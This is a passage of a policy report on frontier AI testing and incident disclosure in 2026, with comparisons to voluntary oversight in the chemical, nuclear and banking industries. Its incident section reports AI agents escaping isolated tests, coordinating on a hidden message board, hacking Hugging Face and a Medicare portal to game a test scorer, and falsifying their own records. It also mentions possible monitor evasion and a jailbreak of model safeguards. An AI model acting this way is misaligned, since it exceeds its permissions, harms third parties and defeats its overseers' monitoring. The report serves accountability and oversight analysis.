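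After the test, the evaluators share information with the developer, which decides what to do with it. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements". The public learns much less. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. In its announcement, NIST gave no results and did not say whether any developer had changed a model in response.

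### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a second route for testing models before release. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and helps protect government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

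The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose together which partners get early access, for example to protect critical infrastructure.

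Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government only three days would still be within the order's terms. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had postponed signing in May, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all spoken with him shortly before the postponement, though that does not prove they changed his mind.

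The order's classified tests cover only cyber capabilities. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks, but the order does not name it. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, while the Commerce Department is only a consultant, through NIST's director. A developer could therefore have to deal with two groups of government testers. A separate plan, described in another edition of Axios' *AI+ Government*, gave agencies until October to create a programme in which national security agencies and frontier companies would share threat intelligence and red-team models together.

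The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, its measures or when companies would start using it, according to Sherri Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that it was still unpublished. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but it is less clear why the public can't know how long a test lasts, who receives the results or what happens if a model does badly. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

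### What the UK institute found

The UK institute has published more precise findings on cyberattacks. In one exercise, a model has to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement well. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. The results are much clearer evidence that both versions could sometimes finish a long attack. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would have to succeed at about 96% of them to finish three times in ten, and at about 98% to finish six times in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a small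 gain in reliability at each step can double the rate of complete attacks.

An attacker can also try more than once. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. This figure doesn't transfer directly from the simulation to a real network, where defenders may notice a failed attempt and block the next one.

In findings from July, the institute reported that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Even if the rate in ordinary use were ten times lower, a company running 10,000 similar tasks a day would see unsanctioned actions in about 80 of them. The count doesn't measure how harmful the actions were, and a model with access to the live internet can do real damage even during a test.

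### What followed from the findings

These results would matter most if they had led a developer to delay a release or strengthen its safeguards, but the public record doesn't show that any of them did, including those from May and July. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Hadas Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a group of key partners because the model could exploit software flaws. Anthropic made that decision itself, and there is no public evidence of how much the British tests influenced it. The institute may have influenced developers in private, but outsiders can't confirm this.

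The Commerce Department, rather than either institute, made the best-documented government intervention of 2026. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic a private letter imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic needed permission before it could let any foreign national, including its own employees, use the models anywhere in the world. It disabled both models for its customers, presumably because it couldn't reliably separate Americans from everyone else.

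Fable 5 was Anthropic's public version of Mythos, with safeguards to contain its cyber abilities. The government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. CNN reported that the partner was Amazon, which also develops AI models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. If so, suspending Fable 5 alone would have done little to reduce the danger. An independent institute could have tried the same methods on rival models and published a general comparison, which would have helped outsiders decide who was right.

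The department eased the controls on Mythos on 26 June so that selected organisations could use it, and lifted the rest on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. The letter, as quoted, does not show which safeguards changed or what test the models passed.

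At first, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small number of approved partners because the White House asked it to. OpenAI said at the time that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked having the government pick his customers.

All this happened within a month of an order that expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls on Anthropic as "effectively creating a licensing regime". The controls are legally compatible with the order, which states only that its section on testing creates no licensing power, and leaves in place any powers officials may have under other laws. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the controls raised the question of whether export-control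 law allows the government to regulate access to an AI model. The government withdrew the controls without settling that question.

The episode shows that the American government can stop a model within days. But it acted against one company, by private letter and without a published standard, so other developers would have had difficulty working out how to avoid the same treatment.

### Weaknesses of testing by invitation

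A developer that dislikes the terms of a test can refuse it, or hand over the model so late that the evaluators have little time. No official can fine the developer for either. Rivals, customers or politicians may react to a bad result, but only if they learn of it.

Developers can also withhold future models from an institute that embarrasses them, which gives the institute a reason to soften its reports or keep them private. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a cautious report looks the same whether the evaluators feared losing access or had little to criticise.

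Governments can also change an institute's purpose and staff. When Lutnick renamed the American institute, he presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", although Tom's Hardware found that its core work stayed much the same. In 2026 the administration forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. The Washington Post had reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Burns had given up his shares in the company and moved across the country to take the job. A government has to guard against conflicts of interest, but many people who understand frontier models well have worked for the companies that build them, so excluding them shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

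Making the tests compulsory would solve only some of these problems. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law requiring CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A short-staffed institute would therefore do little to restrain developers. Khan also objects that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies whose models it evaluates. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stronger system, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

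### The case for cooperation

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that evaluators who are trusted get help that a legal demand might not secure. Developers give CAISI models without safeguards, which they would be reluctant to let anyone else handle, and their engineers can explain how to get the best performance from a new model. A company facing a hostile regulator might have its lawyers answer every question and supply only what the law required. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. She said this on the day of the announcement, so her praise is weak evidence of how well the tests work.

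Anthropic's relations with the government provide a better test of the argument. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over a contract and its limits on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. Its agreement with CAISI survived, and the two sides renegotiated it. This suggests that engineers and government scientists can cooperate while their superiors fight in court, perhaps partly because CAISI has no power to punish the company. But Anthropic also cooperated in June, when the Commerce Department used coercion, and it made its promises within three weeks.

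A legal power to compel access need not end cooperation, and may sometimes increase it. But developers could also share less over time if they came to fear that what they told testers might be used to block their products. A law could reduce that fear by separating the scientists who run the tests from the officials who decide on penalties. Nobody has tried this with frontier models for long enough to know whether it would preserve the openness that CAISI relies on now.

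### The US task force after the Accord

On 4 October 2026, five days after the Accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force does not test models itself. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

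Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. It has 120 days to produce its findings, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the control of models and accountability for them.

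Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter includes a proposal to examine whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would require every laboratory to do roughly what Anthropic promised in June to get its models back. But the task force can only recommend the duty in its report to Trump and his chief of staff, and Congress would have to pass the law.

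El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that nothing the White House had released by early October gave the task force a role in enforcing the Accord. The task force can still put some pressure on the signatories. At the meeting on 3 December, where officials and companies set the Accord's target dates, companies had to discuss their progress with people who have influence over federal contracts and investigations. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's vice chairs, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. The commission has that power under its own statute, and his membership of the task force does not add to it.

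Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to finance as an example, where the Commission and the Federal Reserve worked with the industry to develop ways of managing risk. But both bodies have legal powers over the firms they deal with, so their experience is better evidence for cooperation backed by law than for cooperation alone.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has helped draft a federal AI bill, criticised the task force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. The task force's report may partly answer his question, particularly if it recommends the duty to report incidents. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista, so enacting that duty would require him to change his mind or Congress to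 act without his support.

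## What the incidents of 2026 show about detection and disclosure

A duty to report AI incidents, which the US task force is to consider, would work only if developers noticed the incidents. In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into outside organisations' systems during tests and training, without anyone telling them to. These cases show how quickly developers discovered what their models had done and how long they then took to tell the people affected.

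### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran the tests in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion, and its staff shut the agents out.

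Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, stated that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used a model it ran on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

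OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. On 20 July they alerted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

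In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but it concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face could stop the attack without OpenAI's help, but it might never have learned whose agents had carried it out if OpenAI had stayed silent.

OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test whose agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level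 control of it. They repaired the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were unaware of the message board's existence or significance, although other staff had come across a message board in May and June. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), interprets the technical report as showing that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

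OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if the person receiving it had let the test continue, as happened on 27 June.

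The company has since required this monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It is also building a system that will end a test automatically if staff do not respond to an alert. Both changes address failures, but METR and Redwood's pilot review found that agents might have been able to evade the monitors.

### What METR could investigate

OpenAI separately invited METR and Redwood to study the attack itself. Three researchers spent six days on site, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

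The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received a copy of the agents' main message board, along with transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning. At first OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI added a broader, overlapping set of nearly 1,200. To check the final collection, METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had sent them, and estimated that the collection included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

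METR found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat the test's automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in, even though agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

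Some agents falsified their records, which is the most worrying finding for anyone who relies on monitoring. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. METR found only small trials of this technique, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they meant to fool the scorer, not human reviewers. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler falsification. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

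METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These agents made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its own agents had misrepresented some of the evidence.

The terms of METR's investigation excluded the warning signs from May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. The investigation therefore provides independent evidence about what the agents did, but the account of why OpenAI's staff failed to stop them comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

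METR also could not run the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack, and could not search the training data for similar behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR believes a thorough investigation should let outsiders search that data and run every model involved.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing. METR stands by its findings and deserves credit for the admission, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

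### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent retrieved data that were not public, and the government did not notice. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

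OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review its records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to government papers summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, 29 days later. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman about a week before the email, though this does not show that Altman knew about the breach at the time.

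The government was also slow. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, but the agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. The institute seems to have heard then partly because a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told it.

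The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. An affected organisation may have a good reason to delay publication, such as needing to fix the weakness first, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment. Telling the victim therefore does not guarantee that the public will find out. By 24 September, fourteen weeks after it happened, the breach was public (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026).

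OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A short warning in August could have contained errors, but it would have let the agency protect the portal while OpenAI continued investigating. Kwon accepted that it is better to share partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

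OpenAI has since given faster notice of at least one hack. Kwon said real-time monitoring had let it alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

### How long disclosure took

Other cases have less complete timelines. Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). They had occurred during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. Meta also disclosed an incident before the White House Accord, while Google confirmed one only after a press report.

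OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about this but would not say when the report had arrived, according to Fortune (2026).

The table gives the dates for each case. "Unknown" marks a point that is not firmly established.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the developer told those affected | When the public knew |
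|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July, 9 days after the attack began | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September, 84 days after the breach | By 24 September |
| OpenAI and New South Wales | Unknown | OpenAI | Unknown | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |
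| OpenAI and the German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 29 September |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | After a press report |

OpenAI's two longest delays had different causes. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and nearly all of that delay came from failing to notice the incident. It took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach and then at least 29 more to report it. Better monitoring would shorten delays in detection. Delays in reporting depend on a company's decisions, and a deadline would probably do more to shorten them.

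The two cases also suggest that victims are more likely to notice a large attack than a brief intrusion. Over a weekend, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a technology company with its own AI-based monitoring. A single agent entered Services Australia's Medicare portal and read some files. Two cases do not establish a rule, but many organisations that hold sensitive data are probably closer to Services Australia than to Hugging Face in their ability to detect an AI agent.

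### Danger during tests and training

OpenAI isolated the tests because it had foreseen that an agent under test might try to reach the internet. But its safety framework did not prepare it well for what happened. For models below the Critical threshold, the framework required strong safeguards only before release. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so that requirement would never have applied to it.

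Other companies were probably little better prepared, since most of their frameworks scored very poorly on safeguards against loss of control. Removing a model's safeguards for a test makes sense if the test environment is secure. Otherwise, the company is giving its most capable agents a difficult hacking task when the fewest safeguards are in place.

OpenAI's plan for safety incidents also lacked a procedure for misaligned behaviour, which the company said did not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It started adding one only after the attack. The new procedure sets out when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Clear rules like these might have changed the decision on 27 June, when the staff on call had the relevant facts but let the test run.

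AI agents can also escape during outside testing. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI post about an incident at Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models. Irregular had given a fictional target a name that matched a real website, and a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. OpenAI's model broke into the real site. The same post covers an attack during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Many experts recommend more testing by independent organisations, but this would also create more places where an agent can escape.

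### What companies searched for and published

Much of this information is public because the companies looked for it and released it. Fortune notes that no US federal law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, although the EU AI Act may have done so in some cases. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. The review covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

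Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. OpenAI also gave METR over a thousand transcripts, and METR praised this sharing as an excellent precedent.

By mid-September, OpenAI had also committed to publishing incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that needed a minor investigation within twelve, according to press coverage that an Australian official quoted in an email. By then, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than a month. The deadlines apparently applied only once the company considered an incident ready, or nearly ready, for disclosure, so they did little to limit how long it could take to reach that point.

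The timing also weakens the case for relying on voluntary searches. OpenAI's large review came after Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and Orr said Anthropic's did too. Without that disclosure, both companies would have had less reason to look. Kwon said OpenAI would support a mandatory disclosure framework because it would set clear expectations, and the Australian government has since accepted a recommendation to introduce one with time limits.

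### Incidents that nobody can count

The known cases include only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed. OpenAI accounts for most of them. Its agents may have caused more breaches than other developers' agents, or it may have searched more thoroughly and disclosed more of what it found. A company that kept poor records and never looked for incidents would appear to have had the fewest. A rise in reported incidents during 2026 would not by itself show that models became more dangerous, because companies also started searching in earnest that summer.

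Even a thorough search can find only what a developer's logs contain, and agents falsified some of the records that METR examined. The developer also has to decide what counts as an incident. An agent that uses a password someone left on a public website has done something less serious than one that takes over a server, and two companies could easily set different thresholds.

Separate lists from developers and victims would help estimate the total number of breaches. Suppose a developer finds 100 breaches, victims independently report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer has then found half of the breaches that victims noticed. If it has also found half of those that victims missed, the true total is about 200. This estimate would be too low if conspicuous attacks tend to appear on both lists, which seems likely. The method also works only if victims compile their list without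 first hearing from the developer, and in the Medicare case the victim learned of the breach from OpenAI.

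## The record of voluntary oversight in other industries

Frontier AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023 and admitting embedded evaluators in 2026, so there has been little time to see what these measures achieve. Voluntary oversight has a longer record in other industries. American chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and investment banks joined voluntary schemes to limit the dangers they posed to the public, and researchers or government inspectors later examined the results.

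### Chemicals: a code without penalties

After an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies damaged the reputations of careful ones. In 1989 the industry's main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

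Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but didn't specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but didn't say by how much, so in principle a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly self-assessment, signed by its chief executive, that nobody outside the company had to check. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox (2000) studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this approach, since it limits how far competitors can punish one another.

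King and Lenox tested two predictions. Many economists expected companies to join to improve their reputations and then do little. Other scholars expected members to improve even without penalties, because of embarrassment in front of fellow executives, shared values and practical advice.

US law requires facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox had data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these companies took part in Responsible Care, and they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each one by how far it was above or below that level. This avoided penalizing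 companies merely for making products that are dirty to manufacture.

The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not. After joining, they also improved more slowly than those companies, by a difference of about 0.045 standard deviations a year on the plant scores. Compared with the years before 1990, non-members' yearly cuts in total emissions were about 11 percentage points larger once the programme began, while members' cuts were less than 2 points larger.

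King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than other companies, but it is less certain that membership itself slowed improvement. When they used a method that relies on companies joining or leaving during the period, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies did either. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier at the start. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

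Gamper-Rabindran and Finger re-examined the question in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They objected that companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in other ways that affect pollution. They also distrusted the figures King and Lenox had used to estimate changes in plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

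Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked at why companies joined Responsible Care. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana also becomes part of the programme, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Such cases let them compare plants inside and outside the programme more fairly, provided that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the others.

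The study found no reduction in pollution relative to comparable plants outside the programme. In several of its calculations, members' toxic air pollution, adjusted for plant size, rose by 7–9% relative to the others. The average plant was cutting this pollution by 6% a year, so joining set a plant back by roughly a year. Two studies using different methods therefore found no measurable benefit from the programme in its first decade.

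Responsible Care had no outside certification before 2002. King later reported more favourable results in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business. After changes to the programme, members were more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. This fits the idea that outside checks help, but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them. King and his colleagues also found that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the industry. Such a scheme can evidently reward its members for reassuring the public, which is easier than reducing the danger.

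### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, although no law required them to. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is now a member, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams experienced in running reactors to examine its members' plants. A nuclear consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* said that INPO's oversight "goes well beyond" that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. After each visit, INPO scores the site from 1 (best) to 4. It shares lessons across the industry but does not publish the evaluations.

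The public never sees the results of INPO's evaluations, but utilities' chief executives have to attend a meeting about them, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported. The head of a badly run plant therefore faces colleagues who know about it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, which ran dozens of power plants, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. INPO had made the nuclear plants hard for him to ignore.

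The executives also have a financial interest in the safety of one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, operators share the cost of a serious accident at any one plant. Devanney, who writes an opinionated blog on nuclear power, argues that this led the industry to set up INPO and that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right about insurance, operators have little practical choice about joining, even though the law does not require it. INPO lists Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers property damage, decontamination and interruptions in supply, among its partners, but this does not show that the insurer requires membership.

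Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Rees gave much of the credit to the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox recount that INPO twice showed its assessment of a member to the NRC. The NRC could then make its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked having its plant shut down.

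The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Rees wrote a case history without a comparison group, and a later researcher would struggle to find one. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly all the firms in an industry adopt a programme at the same time, its effect is hard to isolate. The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, but such accidents are rare anyway. If American plants without INPO would have had one on average over the same decades, there would still have been about a 37% chance of none. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, said that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit for the industry's improvement.

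INPO may also have depended on every operator joining. Several start-ups that want to build new kinds of reactor have recently been reluctant to join, although one of them, TerraPower, has become a member. If a start-up stayed out and had an accident, INPO's members would still suffer for it.

### Investment banks: supervision by consent

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, under which an investment bank's parent company could agree to let the SEC supervise the entire group. The SEC already supervised broker-dealers, the parts of investment banks that trade securities for customers and for the bank itself. But no agency had the authority to supervise the parent companies of the large independent investment banks, where much of the risk lay.

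The banks had good reasons to agree. A member could use its own mathematical models, rather than the less favourable standard rule, to calculate how much capital its broker-dealer had to hold. (Capital is a bank's assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses.) Membership also satisfied a European Union rule that would otherwise have significantly restricted American banks' European business.

In return, the parent company had to hold capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets. It also had to keep enough liquid assets to survive a year without unsecured loans, maintain a risk-control system, report regularly and let the SEC examine its records. Seven banks joined. The Federal Reserve already supervised two of them, Citigroup and JP Morgan, so the SEC oversaw only Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley as whole groups. In 2008 the SEC had about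 13 people to monitor these five and seven to inspect them.

Bear Stearns, which had invested heavily in mortgage-backed securities, collapsed in March 2008. Its assets were about 33 times its capital, so a fall of around 3% in their value could have wiped out that capital. When rumours spread that the bank was short of cash, lenders stopped renewing even loans backed by good collateral. Bear Stearns avoided bankruptcy only because JP Morgan bought it with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

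According to its own figures, Bear Stearns met the programme's capital requirement throughout, including in its final week. Its liquidity rose from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to a peak of $21 billion in early March 2008. The programme's designers had planned for lenders refusing unsecured loans in a crisis, but not for secured loans disappearing as well.

The SEC's Office of Inspector General audited the programme after a request from the Senate. According to its report, *SEC’s Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), SEC staff knew that Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings exceeded the bank's internal limits. They knew that its risk managers were short-staffed, worked too closely with the traders and at times lacked expertise in mortgages. Yet they did not make the bank reduce its holdings or its debt, and they missed opportunities to press it to fix its risk management. The SEC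 had also admitted four of the five banks to the programme before completing their inspections, and its staff let the banks' internal auditors do critical work that the rules reserved for external auditors.

The Inspector General's audit shows that inspectors can have access, find the right problems and still change very little. An expert who worked on the audit noted that the staff acted as though they had no mandate to demand more capital while Bear Stearns's ratio was above 10%. The audit does not show that stricter supervision would have saved the bank, because the Inspector General did not try to establish why it collapsed.

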